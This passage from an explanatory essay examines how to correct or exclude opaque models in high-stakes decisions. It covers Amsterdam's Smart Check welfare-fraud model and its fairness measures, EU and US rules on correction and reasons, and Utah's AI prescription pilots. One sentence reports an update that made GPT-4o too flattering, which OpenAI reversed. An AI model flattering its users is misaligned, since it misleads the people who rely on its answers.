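Amsterdam measured fairness by the share of everyone in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The first two columns of figures below show this and three other measures, which Lighthouse Reports calculated for the original model. The last column shows a hypothetical correction in which the model stops flagging 80 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. Half of those 80 had been flagged wrongly.

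| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Non-Dutch after a hypothetical correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% | 45.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% | 34.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | 30.4% |

The correction equalizes the city's chosen measure. It also narrows the gap in the third row from 18 points to 8, but widens the gap in the last row from 6 to 9. A flag on a Dutch applicant was already more likely to be wrong, and the correction removes the least certain flags only from the other group. The gap on this measure also grew substantially in the real model after reweighting.

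A short calculation shows why the measures cannot all be equal. Let b be the share of a group that deserves investigation, f the share that the model flags and s the share that it flags wrongly. Then:

wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged = s / f

wrongly flagged, as a share of people who did not need investigating = s / (1 − b)

The published figures imply that b was about 0.47 for Dutch applicants and 0.60 for non-Dutch applicants. If s is above zero and the same for both groups, s / (1 − b) must differ between the groups. Both quantities can be equal across groups only if the model never flags anyone wrongly or the groups have the same b.

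A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports go too far in writing that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. But an owner cannot close every gap, and so has to decide which errors matter most. The calculation also depends on the investigators' judgements being correct. If they were too ready to find fault with foreigners, the true b for non-Dutch applicants was lower than 0.60, and even the measure that the city equalised was wrong.

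Correcting for nationality also affected parents, a group the city had not examined. The original model was more likely to flag parents wrongly than other people, and reweighting increased the difference. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had similarly warned that equal treatment of migrants as a whole would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain postcodes.

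### The 2023 pilot

Smart Check then screened nearly 1,600 real applications in a pilot in the summer of 2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man, and more likely to wrongly flag a Dutch applicant than a foreign one. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city stopped the pilot that November after spending roughly €500,000 and went back to using caseworkers, whom its own analysis found to be biased against women and Dutch people.

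The unrepresentative training data probably explain the excess of investigations. The model flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. If half the training cases deserved investigation but only 7 percent of real applications did, the odds behind each score were far too high:

real odds at the threshold = (0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.096

An applicant at the threshold then had only about a 9 percent chance of needing an investigation. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have solved this by raising the threshold, a patch to the model's outputs.

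It is harder to explain why the bias reversed, and Lighthouse Reports does not claim to know. Chance may have contributed. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of the men, it wrongly flagged about 18 percent of the women. A gap at least that large would occur about 8 percent of the time if there were no real difference. The applicants in the pilot may also have differed from those in the test, or the investigators may have judged them differently. The pilot is therefore good evidence that the fairness seen in testing did not carry over, but weaker evidence that the model had acquired a lasting bias against women.

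The published data do not allow a firmer answer. Privacy law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them totals. Those totals cover single groups, such as women or parents, but not combinations of groups. The city also could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test cases, and some results for the reweighted model differed slightly from those in its own report.

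Being able to read the model did not prevent any of this. People could see how Smart Check used an applicant's assets or addresses, but the model had no term for gender or nationality that they could delete. The bias came from how 15 acceptable-looking features were distributed among groups, and people could detect it only by comparing results. Retraining did not solve the problem either, because the reweighted model was trained on the same 3,400 investigations and the same subjective labels.

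The health algorithm improved because its owner could replace a poor label with an existing, better one. Amsterdam had no better label, and to get one it would have had to investigate a random sample of applicants by consistent rules, including many whom nobody suspected. The council of welfare recipients put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3 percent. At that rate, a random sample as large as the original training set would have contained only about 100 fraudulent applications, and the city would have had to investigate some 3,300 honest applicants to find them.

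## When to exclude an opaque system

Amsterdam dropped Smart Check only after a pilot on real applicants had gone wrong. The owner of an opaque model would rather know beforehand whether to use it for a high-stakes decision at all. The evidence on patches, audits and retraining suggests six possible grounds for ruling it out:

- An equally accurate readable model exists.
- The person affected has a right to specific reasons.
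- Mistakes are irreversible, or nobody can appeal against them.
- Nobody ever observes the outcomes that would expose a fault.
- The test data do not represent the people affected.
- The owner cannot check a patch or undo it.

### How the criteria handle known cases

Rudin's strict rule excludes an opaque model whenever a readable one does the job equally well, because the opaque model then brings a risk of hidden faults with no added benefit. The rule works for the pneumonia data, where the additive model of 2015 roughly matched the opaque models. It doesn't help where no readable model is as good. A hospital chatbot that interprets patients' descriptions of their symptoms would pass, however dangerous, because nobody has a readable model that handles free text as well. The rule also needs a minimum margin of accuracy by which an opaque model must beat a readable one. Each accuracy figure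 for the pneumonia data was uncertain by about 0.01, so without a margin a vendor could claim an advantage of 0.005, which is too small for those data to confirm.

Reasons help most when people can act on them. An applicant who is refused a loan over a debt she has already repaid can have the record corrected. But a reason can be true and specific without revealing a bias. A hospital using the health algorithm that predicted costs could have truthfully told each rejected patient that her predicted costs were too low. A Black patient could not have learned from this that equally sick white patients had higher predicted costs. Finding that kind of bias requires comparing people, and an explanation normally concerns only one person.

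Excluding an opaque model because its mistakes are irreversible ignores the irreversible mistakes that happen without it. Irreversibility does distinguish sending home a pneumonia patient, who may die, from mislabelling a photograph. But doctors who suspect sepsis in a premature baby can do harm by treating the baby or by waiting. Suppose they miss 20 cases in 1,000 on their own and 12 with the help of an opaque model. Banning the model would then add eight irreversible mistakes. In courts and welfare offices, where somebody has time to look again, a more useful test is whether a decision can be appealed, as long as the reviewer does more than rerun the model.

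Missing outcomes are a serious problem in hiring. An employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed, so it cannot tell from its records whether a model is rejecting good candidates. Reading the model is then one of the few checks left, which makes opacity a greater drawback. Some faults can still be found without outcomes. Karvonen and Marks found racial gaps by comparing paired résumés, without any data on job performance. Some owners can also obtain the missing outcomes by overriding the model in a few randomly chosen cases. An employer could do this by interviewing applicants its model had rejected, but a hospital could not do it by sending home patients its model considered likely to die.

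The criterion about test data would have helped a Copenhagen hospital considering IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose reliability differed between there and New York. It would not have excluded the pneumonia network, because the test patients were typical and only their treatment was misleading. Taken literally, the criterion would exclude every model, because no test set has enough people with every combination of age, sex and illness. So an owner has to decide which groups matter and what failure rate is too high. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 percent in one group takes about 300 test cases from that group without a failure, by the rule of three.

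A hospital should be wary of renting a model that the vendor updates without notice, because the hospital could not rerun its tests on the new version or return to the old one. When an update made GPT-4o too flattering, OpenAI could undo it in about a day because it still had the previous version. But a model can remain faulty even when a patch is easy to check and undo. Amazon's engineers could test whether the word "women's" still lowered a résumé's rating, and could have reversed their change, without learning how "executed" and "captured" affected ratings.

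Irreversible mistakes, unobserved outcomes and unrepresentative data are also problems for a readable model or a panel of doctors. They count against an opaque model in particular when reading a model could reveal faults that testing cannot. The case for exclusion is strongest when mistakes are grave and irreversible and nobody will observe the outcomes that would expose them. Tests and experience are then unlikely to reveal a fault in time, but an owner who can read the model might still find it.

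### Laws that require correction

The EU's AI Act (2024) classifies AI systems used in employment, education and access to essential services as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Under *Article 20*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a provider (the company that puts the system on the market) that has reason to think a high-risk system does not comply must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate", and tell its customers. If the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

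The Act thus offers repair and exclusion as alternatives without ranking them. Opacity makes the required investigation harder but does not always prevent it. For example, the physicists who repaired OmniLearned traced its fault to two datasets with different energy limits.

A high-risk system that has passed its conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, may need a new one after a correction. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires this after a "substantial modification", which, under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, includes any change that may affect compliance. Changes a system makes as it keeps learning in use are exempt if the provider specified them beforehand and the first assessment covered them.

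A patch for an unforeseen bias will rarely qualify for that exception. Whether it needs a new assessment depends on what else it might change, and the experiments on spillover suggest that the side effects of editing a model's weights are hard to predict. A provider may therefore have to correct a system at once and have the corrected version reassessed. It can disable the system in the meantime, which protects the people affected but leaves customers without it.

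These duties are not yet in force. The rules for high-risk systems were due to begin applying in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them that July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The rules were delayed partly because European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for technical standards that providers could follow. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

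Older systems also get a grace period, and the amendment clarified its scope, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Under Article 111 of the Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply either way. The rule for older systems gives private owners a reason to avoid thorough repairs because replacing the core of a biased hiring model, for example, could bring it under the Act.

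The amendment makes correction easier in another respect. An owner needs data on people's race or religion to compare a model's errors across those groups, but European data protection law normally forbids processing such data. The AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends the permission to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI, where processing is strictly necessary to find and correct bias.

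The same regulation prohibits providers from offering a system that foreseeably and repeatably generates sexual images of real people without their consent, unless reasonable safeguards prevent this and correct failures. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. Acceptable safeguards include output filters, carefully designed prompts and training a model to refuse. The law therefore allows providers to patch opaque models, but they have to show that the patches prevent the harm or reduce it enough.

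The US Food and Drug Administration can approve some changes to medical devices in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make to its software, how it will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This suits planned retraining, such as retraining on records from additional hospitals, where the updated model must reach a minimum accuracy for each group of patients. It suits unexpected faults less well, because the agency wants specific changes that it can evaluate, and a manufacturer can't specify a patch before the fault is found.

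For federal agencies, the White House budget office went further in its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum applies to "high-impact" AI, whose outputs are a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices, including testing before use, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. They had to stop any use that did not comply, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver. An opaque model can satisfy all of these practices, and making a model readable does not remove the need to monitor it.

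### Laws that require reasons

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-203/22 that people in this position have a right to know the procedure and principles by which a system actually used their data to reach the result. The explanation must be understandable, so a complex formula is not enough. It may be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

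This right comes from data protection law that already applies, so it does not depend on the postponed parts of the AI Act. The owner of an opaque model can often satisfy it by rerunning the model with a different input, such as a longer payment history.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses a credit application to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough.

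Identifying the principal reasons can be difficult when features interact. Suppose a model rejects applicants who have both more than $20,000 of debt and a credit history shorter than three years. An applicant with $25,000 of debt and a two-year history would have got the loan with either less debt or a longer history, so neither feature counted more than the other. The lender could explain this rejection by stating the whole rule. An opaque model that combines hundreds of features in this way has no short rule to state, so the lender has to choose a method for ranking the features, and different methods may produce different reasons.

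In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau concluded that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. This comes closer than any of the other rules to excluding opaque models, but a lender that can extract accurate reasons from one would still comply. The circular was guidance and created no new duty. The Act itself requires lenders to give applicants reasons, so the bureau can change how actively it enforces that duty, but only Congress can repeal it.

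None of these laws excludes a model merely because people cannot read it. Article 13 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it properly, but it does not require every term to be open to inspection. Keeping opaque models out of a decision altogether would require a new rule or a buyer who insists on it.

### Utah's acne pilot

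Utah temporarily suspends some of its rules so that companies can test AI under state supervision. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that in October 2026 the state let an AI system from Nolla Health write initial prescriptions for acne. Adult patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. Within about 15 minutes, they get a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. The AI can prescribe only treatments that go on the skin, and the company's clinicians handle anything else.

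ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of how doctors' supervision will loosen:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve each prescription before the patient receives it. This lasts at least four weeks.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This lasts at least eight weeks.
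3. After that, a physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or one that the AI passed to a human.

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 percent agreement between the AI and physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The pilot began on 5 October, so the third stage cannot start before 28 December.

The contract adds safeguards. It runs for 12 months and states that it is not an endorsement by the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The company cannot use its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the AI's outputs cause. All parties must sign any change to the agreed proposal and safety protocol. Patients have weekly check-ins, and the company reports monthly to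 the state on how many patients it has treated and how they fared, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

The targets are better at catching common faults than rare ones. If the AI caused a serious adverse event in one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing none among 500 patients would be 0.999^500, or about 61 percent. Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That many cases can reveal much rarer disagreements with doctors, but stored cases cannot show how patients would have reacted to a prescription they never received.

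Average agreement can also hide bias. Suppose ten of the first 100 patients have dark skin, and the AI disagrees with the doctors about five of them but agrees about everyone else. It meets the 95 percent target despite disagreeing about half of the patients with dark skin. The state could prevent this by also requiring a minimum level of agreement for each skin tone, but it would need far more than ten patients in each group.

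In the third stage, faults that cause no obvious side effect could last for some time. If the AI makes five such mistakes in a month and a physician reviews a random tenth of prescriptions, the physician has a 0.9^5, or about 59 percent, chance of missing all five. After three months, the chance of missing all 15 is about 21 percent. This delay may be acceptable when the usual mistake is an ineffective cream, but it would be much less so if the app had mistaken a more serious skin disease for acne.

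The stages might need to start again after a patch, because results from the first 100 patients describe the version of the AI that treated them. If Nolla later retrained its model to correct errors on dark skin, the cautious course would be to have doctors approve the new version's prescriptions in advance until it met the same targets.

### Applying the criteria to three decisions

The table compares the acne pilot with two other uses, assuming that the model in each case is opaque.

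| Criterion | Pneumonia triage | Résumé screening | Acne prescriptions in Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate readable model | Yes, on the hospital's records | Possible for lists of qualifications, unlikely for free text | Unlikely for face scans |
| Need for specific reasons | Doctors need them to judge the score | Strong, especially if nobody reviews a rejection | Weaker, and patients can message a physician |
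| Irreversible mistakes | Yes, patients may die | Applicants seldom get a second look | Usually not |
| Unobserved outcomes | Yes, for high-risk patients treated at home | Yes, for rejected applicants | No, patients have weekly check-ins |
| Unrepresentative test data | Patients are typical, but their treatment misleads | Likely if past hires came mostly from one group | Possible for less common skin tones |
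| Patches hard to check or undo | Easier if the hospital owns the model | Hard if the employer rents it | Protocol changes need the state's signature |

The pneumonia network meets the criteria for exclusion. A hospital would lose little or no measured accuracy by choosing the additive model, mistakes could be fatal, and the records contained no outcomes that would have exposed the asthma fault. The missing outcomes are a problem for the additive model too, so a hospital should not use it to send anyone home without a doctor's judgement, even after correcting its asthma term.

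In résumé screening, the case for excluding an opaque model depends much more on how the employer uses it. If the model rejects applicants automatically, the employer never sees its worst mistakes. If the employer instead runs it only on people recruiters have already turned down, and interviews those it scores highly, most mistakes are unnecessary interviews, which the employer can count, and no applicant is worse off than before. The model could still favour one group, so the employer would need paired tests in either case, but an opaque model is much easier to defend in the second role.

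An employer that hosts the model can edit its activations and run paired tests on every new version. An employer that rents it may not be able to do either, so the same model might be acceptable for one employer but not another.

The acne pilot passes most of the tests, mainly because the company chose a mild condition and treatments that a patient can stop using. We can infer little from this about other prescriptions. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reports that the state approved three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review. Success with acne would be weak evidence that a system could safely prescribe a drug whose side effects appear only after years, because weekly check-ins would not reveal them.

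### Where the two sides would still disagree

An earlier Utah pilot shows that a dispute can continue even when both sides know the safeguards. In January 2026, the state allowed the company Doctronic to use AI to renew existing prescriptions. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state asking it to suspend the pilot immediately, and complained that it had heard about the agreement only after the system was in use. The board argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that without one, patients could stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years.

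The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a physician was still approving every renewal and that the AI had to ask about side effects, interactions and whether the drug was working. The AI could not renew controlled substances and had to pass complicated cases to a physician. The state could also change or cancel the pilot. Public Citizen, a consumer group, supported suspension, while the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The state involved board members in planning the later acne pilot.

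The board's argument was about who should exercise clinical judgement, and a readable model would not have satisfied the board. The state argued that doctors can measure how well an AI exercises that judgement before they hand over more of it. This argument is sound for frequent decisions but weaker for rare ones, because an AI can agree with doctors in 95 percent of renewals and still fail in the few where a doctor's attention matters most.

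For opaque models generally, much of the disagreement concerns the probability of a serious fault that nobody has found. Suppose an opaque model would save one more life per 1,000 patients than the best readable model if it had no hidden fault. Let q be the probability that it has a serious fault that people would have noticed in a readable model, μ the share of patients whom the fault affects, and d the increase in their risk of death. Then:

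expected deaths from the fault = q × μ × d

If μ is 5 percent and d is 10 percentage points, a fault would cause five more deaths per 1,000 patients. The opaque model is the better choice only if q is below 20 percent. A defender who trusts the audits might put q at 5 percent, while Caruana, who says that every medical model he knows of has learned several wrong things, would presumably put it much higher. Audits of planted faults cannot yet settle this, because nobody knows how closely their success rates apply to natural faults. Any serious faults that experts overlook when they read a model would lower q, but nobody has measured how many they overlook.

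Defenders and critics of an opaque model would also compare it with different alternatives. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, told KSL about long waits, high prices and a shortage of health workers. For a patient who would otherwise go untreated, an opaque model may be an improvement, even if a readable one would be better. Critics such as Rudin compare it with the readable model that somebody could have built. The defenders' comparison with no treatment is fair if a readable model is years away, but not if the owner never tried to build one.

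People who agree about an opaque model's effects may still disagree about whether using it is fair. Suppose a model would save ten lives among 1,000 patients but cause three extra deaths among those with asthma. A hospital that counts only total deaths would use it, but one that believes it owes each group of patients care at least as good as before would use it only if it could identify the patients with asthma in advance and treat them separately.
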